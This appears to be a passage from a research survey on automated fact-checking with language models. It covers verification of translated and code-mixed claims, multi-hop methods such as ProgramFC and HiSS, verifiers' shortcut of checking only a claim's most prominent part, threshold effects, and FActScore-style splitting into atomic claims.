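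An attacker can also use translation to get a false claim past a verifier. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) had GPT-4o-mini expand headlines into a few lines and translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to translate each text into English. They report that the model flagged false content poorly on its own but accurately when it could search a database of known false headlines.

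This attack changes the length of the text and the task as well as the language, so the result can't be attributed to translation alone. A model that translates a false text when asked to is also performing the task it was given. The database contained the headlines on which the false texts were based, so the improved system had to recognise a known falsehood, which is easier than checking a new one.

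### Hinglish and romanised text

Many people mix two languages in one sentence (code-mixing), as in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. For *HiFACTMix*, Thakur, Sharma and Chopra (2025) collected 1,500 Hinglish claims by the chief ministers of 28 Indian states, with evidence for each. Their purpose-built system reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the best of the older fine-tuned models. They didn't test a prompted verifier. They also had no versions of the claims in plain Hindi or English, so the figures don't show how much code-mixing affects accuracy.

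Related work suggests that search is the weaker stage. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), mixing English with another language made search models worse across many tasks. In the most extreme example, one model's document-ranking score fell from 60.2 to 25.8 on Japanese mixed with English. A verifier that uses search could therefore fail to find the evidence it needs to judge a claim.

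Language mixing seems to do less damage to the signals inside a language model. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of three models with seven or eight billion parameters to detect answers unfaithful to the supplied text. Classifiers trained on plain Hindi or English still worked on Hinglish, with AUROC between 0.88 and 0.99. The models' own verdicts might still fail, since Llama's Arabic answers were near chance even though a classifier could detect the truth from its internal activity.

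Hindi speakers also often type in Latin letters, a change of script called transliteration. *Script Gap* (2025) found that models sorting health queries in Indian languages did 8.6% worse on average when the text was romanised. Their written reasoning often described the symptoms correctly, but they still chose the wrong category. A verifier could likewise interpret a claim correctly and then give the wrong verdict.

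Converting romanised text back to its own script barely helped in *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), which tested models on dialects of Bangla. Romanisation had erased distinctions between letters, and the rule-based converter restored only 2% to 14% of the texts exactly. A converter that used context to choose between possible spellings might do better. Some models may not need one, since *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which language models represented a concept the same way in either script.

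## Checking multi-hop claims step by step

A verifier can go wrong at several points when checking a multi-hop claim, and the claim may not name the people or places the verifier has to look up. A prompted verifier can work through the claim in steps, and researchers have designed many procedures for this since 2023. All of them require extra computation, and several do no better than asking the same model directly for a verdict.

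### One claim, four methods

Take an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Suppose Marie Duval founded Acme and was born in Lille, which is in France. The claim mentions neither Duval nor Lille, so a search for its wording may find only pages about Acme.

The simplest method is to give the model the claim and any evidence and ask for a direct verdict. The model then has to connect the three facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

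With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes that Duval founded Acme, that she was born in Lille and that Lille is in France before giving its verdict. Each written step can inform the next. But if the model has no evidence about the founder, it may invent one and continue reasoning from it.

In question-by-question checking, the model first uses a search engine to find who founded Acme. It gets the name Marie Duval, then searches for where she was born. The second search uses a name that the claim didn't contain.

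In program-guided checking, the model writes the whole plan before it has any answers:

```
founder = Question("Who founded Acme?")
birthplace = Question("Where was {founder} born?")
fact_1 = Verify("{birthplace} is in France.")
label = Predict(fact_1)
```

Other components then run the program line by line. If the claim also included "Acme makes bicycles", the program would check that part separately and join the two results with "and" in its last line.

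### Claims that need up to four articles

The usual test for these methods is *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 26,171 claims built from Wikipedia. Annotators turned questions that need two articles into claims, then lengthened some claims by replacing a name with a description from another article. "Patrick Carpentier", for example, became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a verifier needs the article on that racing season to identify him. The number of hops in a claim is the number of articles needed to check it, from two to four.

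Replacing a name in a claim with an accurate description adds a hop without changing the claim's label. Comparing a model's verdicts on the short and long versions would therefore measure the effect of the extra hop directly. The evaluations of ProgramFC and its successors instead average over all claims with the same number of hops. Four-hop claims are also longer than two-hop claims, with an average of 32 tokens compared to 19, so a lower score on them may not be due to the extra hops alone.

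HoVer has only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", because annotators could not reliably separate "refuted" from "not enough information". In a sample of 100 claims, another annotator matched the majority label 63% of the time with three verdicts and 90% with two.

Finding the evidence gets much harder with each hop. When Jiang and colleagues ran a keyword search, the top 100 articles included every article needed for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 15% of four-hop claims. Their BERT verifier was right on 73.7% of claims with retrieved evidence and 81.2% with gold evidence. It was still right on 63.7% when given only the claim, so HoVer has some of the giveaway wording that FEVER had.

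### ProgramFC and the source of its gains

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, introduced the program method as ProgramFC. It works as follows:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, reads 20 example claims with their programs and writes a program for the new claim.
2. An interpreter runs the program in order, inserting each answer into the later lines that refer to it. FLAN-T5, a smaller language model, answers the questions and checks the simple statements, using either gold evidence or retrieved paragraphs.
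3. The last line combines the results with "and", "or" and "not" to give a verdict.
4. Codex can write several different programs for the same claim, in which case the majority verdict wins.

The table gives macro-F1 on HoVer, where guessing scores about 50.

| Verifier | Gold evidence, 2 hops | Gold, 3 hops | Gold, 4 hops | Retrieved evidence, 2 hops | Retrieved, 3 hops | Retrieved, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
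| FLAN-T5, direct verdict | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| Codex, direct verdict | 70.6 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| ProgramFC, five programs | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 63.4 | 57.7 |

With gold evidence, a single program improved on FLAN-T5 by only about half a point on two-hop and three-hop claims. Voting over five programs added another 1.6 points on two-hop claims and 2.4 on three-hop claims, so most of the gain came from more computation.

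On four-hop claims, ProgramFC gained 7.6 points with one program, but much of that gain may come from bringing in a stronger model rather than from better reasoning. Codex wrote the program, and when prompted for a verdict directly, it scored 63.5 on the same claims, only 2.2 points below ProgramFC with one program.

The programs improved retrieval more than verdicts. Searching one step at a time raised the share of gold paragraphs that reached the top ten, by 37.1% on four-hop claims. On those claims, using one program raised the verdict score by 3.7 points to 59.2, which is still not far above guessing. That gain was about half the gain with gold evidence. Pan and colleagues report that the programs took four to five times as much computing time as a direct verdict from FLAN-T5.

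### HiSS and the value of search

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) introduces a method called HiSS ("hierarchical step-by-step"). The model splits a claim into parts, generates questions about each part, and answers them one at a time. Before answering a question, it states whether it is confident. If it isn't, the method searches Google for the question and adds the top result to the prompt. Zhang and Gao removed results from fact-checking sites so that the model could not copy a verdict.

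Hierarchical step-by-step (HiSS) prompting was tested with GPT-3.5 on 200 Snopes claims, with three possible verdicts, and 1,251 PolitiFact claims, with six. Asking the model directly for a verdict gave an F1 of 48.5 on Snopes and 27.0 on PolitiFact. HiSS raised these scores to 53.9 and 37.5, but plain chain-of-thought prompting lowered them to 44.4 and 23.7.

One example shows how written reasoning can lead a model to the wrong verdict. The claim was that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes". The model invented speeches in which he said this and answered "true". Human fact-checkers had rated the claim half-true, because Trump had said he loved war "in a certain way" and his remark about nuclear weapons concerned Japan.

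On the Snopes claims, most of HiSS's gain came from search. Without it, HiSS scored 49.8, barely above the direct verdict. Leaving out splitting lowered the score by 1.5 points and leaving out the questions lowered it by 2.9, but on 200 claims those differences amount to only a few verdicts. The model's output indicated confidence on 690 of its 934 questions, and searching for every question would have added only one point.

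### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on HoVer and on EX-FEVER, another set of multi-hop Wikipedia claims. All the verifiers received gold evidence and none could search the web. Every method in the table ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, except ProgramFC, which used Codex and FLAN-T5. The scores are macro-F1.

| Method | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
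|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| HiSS | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 74.9 |
| ProgramFC | 76.3 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| BiDeV (2025) | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| ReflectFact (2026) | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |

HiSS and ProgramFC did worse than a direct verdict on HoVer and better on EX-FEVER, so neither is a reliable improvement. The test is a little unfair to HiSS because it removes the search that had helped most in 2023.

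BiDeV uses several copies of the model in different roles to clarify vague references in the claim and filter the evidence. ReflectFact replaces descriptions with names, splits the claim into questions and answers them from the evidence. It also has the model recheck each reasoning step. When an answer matches the one the model would give from memory, the model must answer again and quote the evidence. Removing the rechecking lowers ReflectFact's scores to within a point of BiDeV's in every column. Removing the quoting lowers them by 0.6 to 1.2 points on HoVer.

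Better retrieval can't explain these gains, because the evidence was the same throughout. It is harder to tell whether the gains come from better reasoning or from more computation. Zhao and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini by using the same number of calls to get repeated direct verdicts and then taking a vote, which would have shown how much the procedure itself contributes.

Other successors train the model. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to ask useful questions. During training, another model predicts the verdict from the answers alone, then again with one answer removed. A question gets the highest reward if removing its answer makes a correct verdict wrong. With gold evidence, the trained model reached 76.4% balanced accuracy on HoVer. Without this training, the same model scored 71.0% with a direct verdict, 70.9% with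 chain-of-thought, 70.2% with HiSS and 65.9% with ProgramFC. QACheck, an earlier question-by-question method, scored 59.1%.

The questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the training data included HoVer claims. When Roy Dipta and colleagues kept the correct verdicts for only 10% of the training claims, the model scored 70.4% on HoVer, no better than the untrained model when it gave a verdict directly. They did not train the same model to give verdicts without questions, so the effect of the questions remains unknown.

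A similar doubt applies to the results in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its model writes out which facts come from the evidence and which conclusions depend on them. Prompting Qwen3-8B to do this without training lowered its average accuracy on HoVer and EX-FEVER from 58.4% to 54.0%. Training raised it to 71.0%. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples reached 73.3%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct and concise reasoning, added only two more points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on claims like those in the test.

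Bu and colleagues also found that ProgramFC raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on four-hop claims to 59.5%, from 48.3% when the model gave a direct verdict. With GPT-3.5, ProgramFC scored 52.6%, well below the 59.6% for direct verdicts. Qwen's direct verdicts were no better than guessing, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### How errors accumulate

If a check has four steps and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is

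0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because an obscure subject makes every step harder. If all four steps fail on the same 5% of claims, the other 95% are checked without error. If no claim has more than one error, the four steps together produce errors on 20% of claims. The share of error-free checks must therefore lie between 80% and 95%, so dependence between steps could make the 81% estimate up to 14 percentage points too low, but only about one point too high.

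An estimate that assumes 95% accuracy per step is too optimistic if that figure is too high or the count leaves out steps. A model may answer "Who founded Acme?" correctly 95% of the time when given the right page, but a search-enabled verifier has to find the page first. If each search succeeds 90% of the time, each step succeeds 85.5% of the time, and all four succeed about 53% of the time. Writing the plan is another step that can fail. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) reports that error-free multi-step searches became rarer as questions needed more steps.

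A verdict can also be right when a step is wrong. Suppose a claim joins four statements with "and", and the verifier checks each with 95% accuracy. It will confirm a true claim 81% of the time. If exactly one statement is false, the verifier will accept the claim only if it misses that error and confirms the other three, which happens about 4% of the time. It rejects the claim the other 96% of the time, sometimes for the wrong reason. Adding more checks makes this kind of verifier more likely to reject true claims.

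Each later step in checking the Acme claim instead depends on the one before it, so one wrong name affects everything after it. If the model mistakes the chief executive for the founder, the verdict depends on where the chief executive was born. If both were born in France, the verdict would be right by luck.

### Where the chain breaks

*PRO-Step* (2026) describes a real case from question answering in which an intermediate step went wrong. A search system looked for the American broadcaster NBC when it needed CBS, repeated the search four times and then made up an answer. A version that checked each step detected the mistake early and changed its search. Such checks can stop an error from spreading, but only if the checker recognises it. In ReflectFact, 33 of 40 sampled errors were factual hallucinations, even though the model had gold evidence and had rechecked its reasoning.

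A program can also misstate the claim. One HoVer claim says that Emery, a ghost town, is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex wrote a program to find which city is near Emery and then check whether that city is near the one by the turnpike. This would have tested the wrong statement even if every answer had been correct. Pan and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts for each number of hops. The share caused by a faulty program rose with the number of hops, from 29% for two-hop claims to 38% for three-hop claims and 77% for four-hop claims. In the rest, the program was sound but FLAN-T5 gave a wrong answer.

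Replacing a description with a name can remove the detail that makes a claim false. Zhao and colleagues describe a verifier that replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with *War Dogs*, a film from a different year, so no later step could catch the wrong date. V and colleagues found that ProgramFC split some numerical claims too finely and others not finely enough, and both errors led to wrong verdicts.

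Models don't always follow the steps, either. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined cases where models departed from the intended structure in multi-hop question answering. In 42.3% of these cases, the model skipped the sub-questions and went straight to an answer, and in 28.6% it failed to produce a sub-question that followed from the previous step.

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with its verdict. ProgramFC rules out one form of this problem because its last line calculates the verdict from the earlier results. Chain-of-thought lacks this safeguard, so a model can write that Duval was born in Lille and still answer "refuted", or reach "supported" from the claim's wording and produce reasons to fit. Roy Dipta and colleagues' training signal suggests a simple test of giving another model the written answers, without the evidence or the verdict, and checking whether it reaches the same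 conclusion.

Changing an intermediate answer would be a stronger test. If a tester replaces Duval with a founder born in Canada, the verdict should change from "supported" to "refuted". If it stays the same, the model isn't using that step. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) is the closest published experiment found for this report. It inserts controlled errors into the work of several cooperating models and compares the results with runs without them. Some of its multi-hop questions come from HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's claims, but it does not test verdicts on claims.

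### Are explicit programs still needed?

A model that reasons at length before answering can make its own plan, so an external plan might add little. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested this on numerical claims by having a model produce several lines of reasoning and selecting the best. Adding sub-questions made the verdicts worse. Some sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the reasoning away from the main point, while the repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost.

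Roy Dipta and colleagues' results point the other way. In their list of the best untrained method for each model size, a direct verdict came first for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, but methods that split the claim came first for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions and for GPT-4.1-mini. This may be because larger models write better questions. However, the top-scoring method may have come first partly by chance, and splitting methods had more chances to do so because there were more of them than direct ones.

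The case for separate steps is stronger when the verifier has to find its own evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points on datasets other than HoVer. By comparison, ReflectFact beat a direct verdict on HoVer by 4 to 7 points with the evidence supplied. Sub-questions can help a verifier pick out the right evidence. For example, a page about Marie Duval looks irrelevant to a claim about Acme until the verifier knows that she founded the company. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested a filter that had to tell useful passages from distractors. On evidence for a later hop, the filter scored 0.546, about chance, when it compared each passage with the whole question, and 0.840 when it used the relevant sub-question.

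A reasoning model with a search tool can ask those questions without a separate program. The HoVer comparisons don't show how well such a model would do, because they use GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and small open models, mostly with the evidence supplied. A fair test on the leading models of late 2026 would give each method the same search engine and amount of computation, and score the intermediate answers as well as the verdicts.

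## Accepting a claim after checking only its most prominent part

Step-by-step methods force a verifier to consider each part of a claim, but a verifier that gives a direct verdict can skip some parts. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed that language models tend to check the most prominent condition in a scientific claim and accept the whole claim if that condition holds, a shortcut they call salient-constraint checking. Unlike a verifier with claim-only bias, which ignores the evidence, a verifier using this shortcut reads the evidence but checks only part of the claim against it.

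### Two rules for accepting a claim

Suppose a claim has parts *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, and *p*₁ is the most prominent. The two rules are:

- Full check: accept the claim if the evidence supports *p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ.
- Shortcut: accept the claim if the evidence supports *p*₁.

They give different verdicts only when the evidence supports *p*₁ but does not support some other part. In a hypothetical drug trial, patients on the drug went from ten headache days a month to six, and patients on a placebo went from ten to seven.

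| Claim | Full check | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug had four fewer headache days a month | accept | accept |
| Patients on the drug had eight fewer headache days a month | reject | reject |
| The drug cut headache days by four a month compared with a placebo | reject | accept |

The prominent part of the third claim is the drop of four days, which the trial did find. But the placebo group improved by three days, so the drug's advantage was only one day. No single figure in the evidence contradicts the claim, so a verifier has to compare the two groups to see that it is false. We call a claim compositionally false if its prominent part is true but the claim as a whole is false.

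Ordinary benchmarks mostly contain claims like the first two. Their false claims usually come from changing one prominent element, such as a number or a relation, and both rules reject them. Both rules also accept every true claim, so a model could get a perfect score with either rule.

Other work also suggests that benchmarks seldom require models to combine much evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on claims from nine datasets. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim. Step-by-step checking appeared in at most 0.9% of cases in any dataset. The datasets are probably harder than these figures suggest, because the analysis left out the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label, which may include many of the hardest. One dataset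 of news summaries did require combining several pieces of information about half the time.

Some systems use prompts that come close to telling the model to check only a claim's main point. Under the prompt in *ClaimCheck*, a claim can still count as supported when detail is missing, "if the main point is well-evidenced". That rule may suit a politician's loosely worded statement better than a claim about who can safely take a drug. *SciLens* (2026) describes a stricter system for scientific claims, which accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every "central" part. That system can still accept a claim with an unsupported part if it fails to recognise the part as central.

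### How the test claims were made

Liu's team started with true claims from three datasets. NLI4CT has claims about reports of breast cancer trials, SciTab has claims about tables in computing papers, and SciVer has claims about charts in computing papers. For each claim, a language model built a graph with three layers: facts stated in the evidence, how those facts relate to one another, and what the relations imply. The model then changed one statement in the second or third layer, left the stated facts alone, and wrote a false claim based on the changed statement. Its instructions prohibited any claim that a single value, cell or sentence could refute.

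One of the researchers checked all 685 candidates and kept 583, of which 203 were about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts. Most of the rejected candidates were ambiguous. The researcher could see the graph and the altered statement, and an error looks more obvious to someone who already knows where it is, so a second person working from the evidence alone might have found more of the claims ambiguous.

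In the first of two published examples, a trial of a treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer admitted only Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. In the false claim, the disease and tumour size are unchanged, but women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A verifier that checks only the medical conditions will accept the claim, as the hypothesis predicts. But one line of the eligibility rules refutes it, so a verifier doesn't need to combine evidence to reject it.

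The second example has a doubtful label. It uses a table comparing methods of processing images, and the altered conclusion is that systems using a method called TVmax have the highest accuracy "across all attention settings". TVmax has the best overall score in two of the table's three settings, and nobody tested it in the third. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, but nothing in the table contradicts it, so the right FEVER verdict would be "not enough information". However, the example gives only the altered conclusion, and the finished claim may have been worded more clearly.

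### Results by model and size

The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model rejected. The last column is the relative fall in accuracy.

| Model | Evidence | Ordinary false claims | Compositionally false claims | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | charts | 92.5 | 87.7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | charts | 87.3 | 60.6 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | trial reports | 93.6 | 73.4 | 22 |
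| Qwen3 0.6B | tables | 86.5 | 27.0 | 69 |

A model that always used the shortcut would accept nearly all the compositionally false claims, because their prominent parts are as well supported as those of true claims. The three larger models rejected most of them, so the shortcut can explain only some of their verdicts. To estimate how many, suppose a model uses the shortcut on a share *s* of claims and always accepts those, and does as well on the rest as it does on ordinary false claims. For Gemini,

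87.3 × (1 − *s*) = 60.6, so *s* ≈ 31%,

which is the relative fall in the table. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 5%. These estimates blame the shortcut for the whole fall, which may be wrong.

GPT-5.4's fall is also too small to be sure of. With 180 chart claims, the margin of error on its 87.7% is about five points either way, as large as the fall. Wording adds more uncertainty. In a side experiment with 50 compositionally false claims of each type, GPT-5-mini's rejection rate rose from 66% to 78% on charts and fell from 82% to 74% on tables after Gemini reworded the claims. Gemini rejected 76% of the reworded claims about trial reports, 72% of those about tables and 66% of those about charts.

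Larger models do better, at least within the Qwen3 family. Liu's team tested these models on tables with the temperature, which controls output randomness, set to zero. The gap between ordinary and compositionally false claims shrank steadily from 59.5 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 8 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. On trial reports, the largest model still had a 20-point gap.

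The researchers attribute the smallest model's failure to a strong tendency to accept claims, but this can't fully explain it, because the model rejected 86.5% of the ordinary false claims. Its gap disappeared at the highest temperature tested. The researchers suggest that the added randomness sometimes made it reject claims correctly by accident, so results from a small model at one temperature should be interpreted cautiously.

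Size can also affect how often a model gives a verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave open models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on 156. The larger models in the study declined to give a verdict far more often, and were no more accurate when they did give one. A difference in accuracy between two models may therefore come from how often each one declines to give a verdict.

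### Strict and lenient instructions

To separate caution from skill, a tester needs to know both the share of true claims a verifier accepts and the share of false claims it accepts. If the verifier scores each claim by how well supported it looks and accepts those above a threshold, raising the threshold lowers both shares. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one share against the other at every threshold. The table shows three points on one invented curve.

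| Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 7% |
| Middle | 84% | 16% |
| Lenient | 93% | 31% |

The strict verifier catches far more false claims than the lenient one, but it is no better at telling true from false. One measure of that ability, called discrimination, is

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted),

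where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. All three rows give a *d′* of about 2. A verifier that accepted 84% of true claims and only 7% of false ones would have a *d′* of about 2.5 and would lie on a better curve.

Liu's team tested five prompts. In the neutral one, they asked the model whether the evidence supported the claim. In the lenient one, they told it not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing, and in the strict one, they told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. In the other two, they combined the lenient and strict rules with an instruction to split the claim into parts first.

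Stricter prompts made models reject more compositionally false claims, but also more true ones. Even with the strictest prompt, which combined splitting with the full-check rule, models were less accurate on compositionally false claims than on ordinary ones. The results for different models and prompts lay along a shared ROC curve. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in their thresholds and that instructions move a model along the curve without improving its reasoning. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the new claims because it rejected claims more readily.

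In a related experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, answered 198 hard science questions and then checked its own solutions, with GPT-5-mini judging the results. The published counts imply that the strict prompt led GPT-4o-mini to reject more of the wrong solutions (88 of 129, up from 75) but also more of the right ones (30 of 69, up from 26). It identified the actual mistake in only 24 of the 88 correct rejections.

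A verifier's threshold can move for reasons unrelated to the claim. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check solutions to mathematics problems. When the conversation already contained a check and repair of a different solution, the share of correct solutions that the models wrongly flagged fell by 3 to 12 percentage points. The threshold moved in all 15 combinations of model and wording. They found no reliable change in *d′*, but they note that their test for one was half as sensitive as their test for a change in threshold.

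The same caution applies to the shared curve. With about 200 compositionally false claims of each type, a rejection rate of 75% has a margin of error of six points either way, so a modest improvement in discrimination could go unnoticed. The word "explicitly" in the strict prompt may also account for some of the true claims rejected under it. Many of the true claims about trials require arithmetic or background knowledge, and a model that rejects one because the report doesn't state it outright is arguably following the instruction.

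A verifier can also give a claim a higher support score with the original evidence than with altered evidence, even when no single threshold reliably separates the two across claims. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 352 scientific claims, each paired with its original table or figure and with a copy altered to make the claim false. A combination of three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, judged both versions correctly for 71.9% of the claims, and the best possible threshold would have raised that only to 72.4%. The combination gave both versions the same verdict in 96 pairs. When Bao and colleagues instead accepted whichever version had the higher support score, they corrected 80 of those pairs, compared with about 48 expected by chance.

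This is because scores vary from claim to claim. If the true and altered versions score 0.9 and 0.8 for one claim and 0.4 and 0.3 for another, no single threshold will classify all four correctly, but the true version scores higher in both pairs. A fixed ROC curve therefore doesn't prove that a model can't detect the error. Comparing versions isn't practical for most fact-checkers, who don't know in advance that exactly one of two versions is right. But the same comparison on the claims from Liu's team would show whether the models can detect compositional errors that their verdicts miss.

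Newer models also make mistakes on these pairs. Judging each version separately, Claude Fable 5 got both right for 74.4% of the claims and GPT-5.5 for 69.9%. Each altered copy contains a single edit, so the test can't show whether the models use the shortcut. Some edits, such as swapped labels in a chart's legend, are impossible to detect from the image, and a few don't make the claim false. The organisers agreed to remove the clearest of those after Bao and colleagues reported them.

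### Did the models skip the check or fail it?

Accuracy may fall simply because the new claims are harder. Suppose a model compares the drug and placebo groups but gets the subtraction wrong, and so accepts the headache claim. A model that never looked at the placebo group would accept it too, so we can't tell from the fall in accuracy alone which mistake a model made.

Compositionally false claims tend to be longer than ordinary ones, so Liu's team rewrote 50 ordinary false claims of each type in a longer, more formal style. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, which means length and formality don't explain the fall in accuracy. The test doesn't rule out other kinds of difficulty, because the rewritten claims still contained one prominent error and required no extra reasoning.

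The models' written reasoning seems to offer more direct evidence. An automated judge scored their reasoning on the trial claims from 0 (checked only the prominent part) to 100 (checked everything). When models correctly rejected a compositionally false claim, their scores averaged between 91 and 92. When they wrongly accepted one, the average was 64 for GPT-5-mini, 65 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

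But the scoring is partly circular. Two of the four criteria refer to the verdict, and one gives the lowest mark to reasoning that "notes gaps but accepts". Wrongly accepting a claim can therefore lower the score even if the model looked at every part. The average score for wrong acceptances is also well above the midpoint of 50, which is closer to a full check than to checking only the most prominent part. A person who scored 50 samples agreed only moderately with the judge (correlation of about 0.47).

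The experiment with instructions is evidence against skipped checks as the main cause. If a model could do every check but stopped early, telling it to list the parts of a claim and check each one should remove most of the errors. The errors persisted, so Liu and colleagues infer that models have trouble combining facts. Their training results also support this inference. When they trained Qwen3-8B on compositional examples, it became more likely to reject claims in general but did not reason better. Aarnes and Setty's training on altered numbers had a similar side effect, as their model began to reject correct ranges.

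Liu's team also supplied models with intermediate facts, which can locate the step that fails. In the headache example, such a fact might be that the placebo group had three fewer headache days a month. If a model still accepts the claim, it must be failing at the final comparison or not using the fact. If it now rejects the claim, the fact made the difference, but this doesn't show that the model had been using the shortcut, because it could have missed the fact earlier either because it didn't work it out or because it miscalculated.

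A better test would be to ask the model about the neglected part separately. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) did something similar with models that had given one-sided verdicts on AVeriTeC claims whose evidence points both ways. When asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of their own errors. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict had been right, so they weren't just answering yes every time. For the headache claim, the separate question would be how much more the drug helped than the placebo. If a model that had accepted the claim answers "one day", it could make the comparison but didn't apply it when judging the claim, whereas an answer of "four days" would mean it couldn't make the comparison.

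The tester should also change which part is prominent while keeping the reasoning the same. "Compared with a placebo, the drug cut headache days by four a month" puts the comparison first, and a second version could move it to a subordinate clause at the end. Models should reject the first version more often if the shortcut causes the errors, but the order should make little difference if the subtraction is too hard. The tester should also include true claims that need the same subtraction, such as one giving the drug's advantage as one day, to show whether a model that rejects the false versions has done the subtraction or just tends to reject comparisons with a placebo.

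## Splitting a text into atomic claims

A verifier that gives one verdict on a whole claim can overlook a false part. One remedy is to split the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and check them separately. This also works for longer texts such as a chatbot's answer, which often mixes true and false statements. But if the split is bad, a verifier can judge every atomic claim correctly and still misjudge the text.

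### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, popularised the procedure as a way to score biographies written by chatbots. A language model splits each sentence into atomic claims, and a verifier checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is

supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims,

averaged over all the biographies that the chatbot agreed to write. In ChatGPT's biographies, a sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden a lot. Human annotators following this procedure gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Those scores describe the models of early 2023.

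The formula gives every atomic claim the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers a biography's score as much as a false accusation of murder. It also does not account for omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledged both points and chose biographies partly because most of the facts in them can be checked against Wikipedia.

### Lost conditions, invented details and repeated facts

Take an invented sentence that is entirely true: "The museum opened in 1974 and is free for children on Sundays." A good split gives two atomic claims, one about the opening date and one about free entry for children on Sundays. Both are supported, so the sentence scores 100%. A bad split might give these four:

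| Atomic claim | Error in the split | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1974 | none | yes |
| The museum opened in the 1970s | repeated fact | yes |
| The museum is free for children | lost condition | no |
| A city grant pays for free entry on Sundays | invented detail | no |

The same true sentence now scores 50%, although the verifier made no mistakes.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, counted such errors in medical answers, which are full of conditions. One answer said that if certain tests were rare, a doctor might recommend a specialist. FActScore's splitting prompt, run on GPT-4o-mini, turned the condition into a fact ("The tests are rare") and the conditional advice into general advice. Two annotators labelled every atomic claim from three chatbot answers, with these results:

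| | FActScore's prompt | MedScore's prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Lost condition | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented detail | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated fact | 18 | 2 | 0 |

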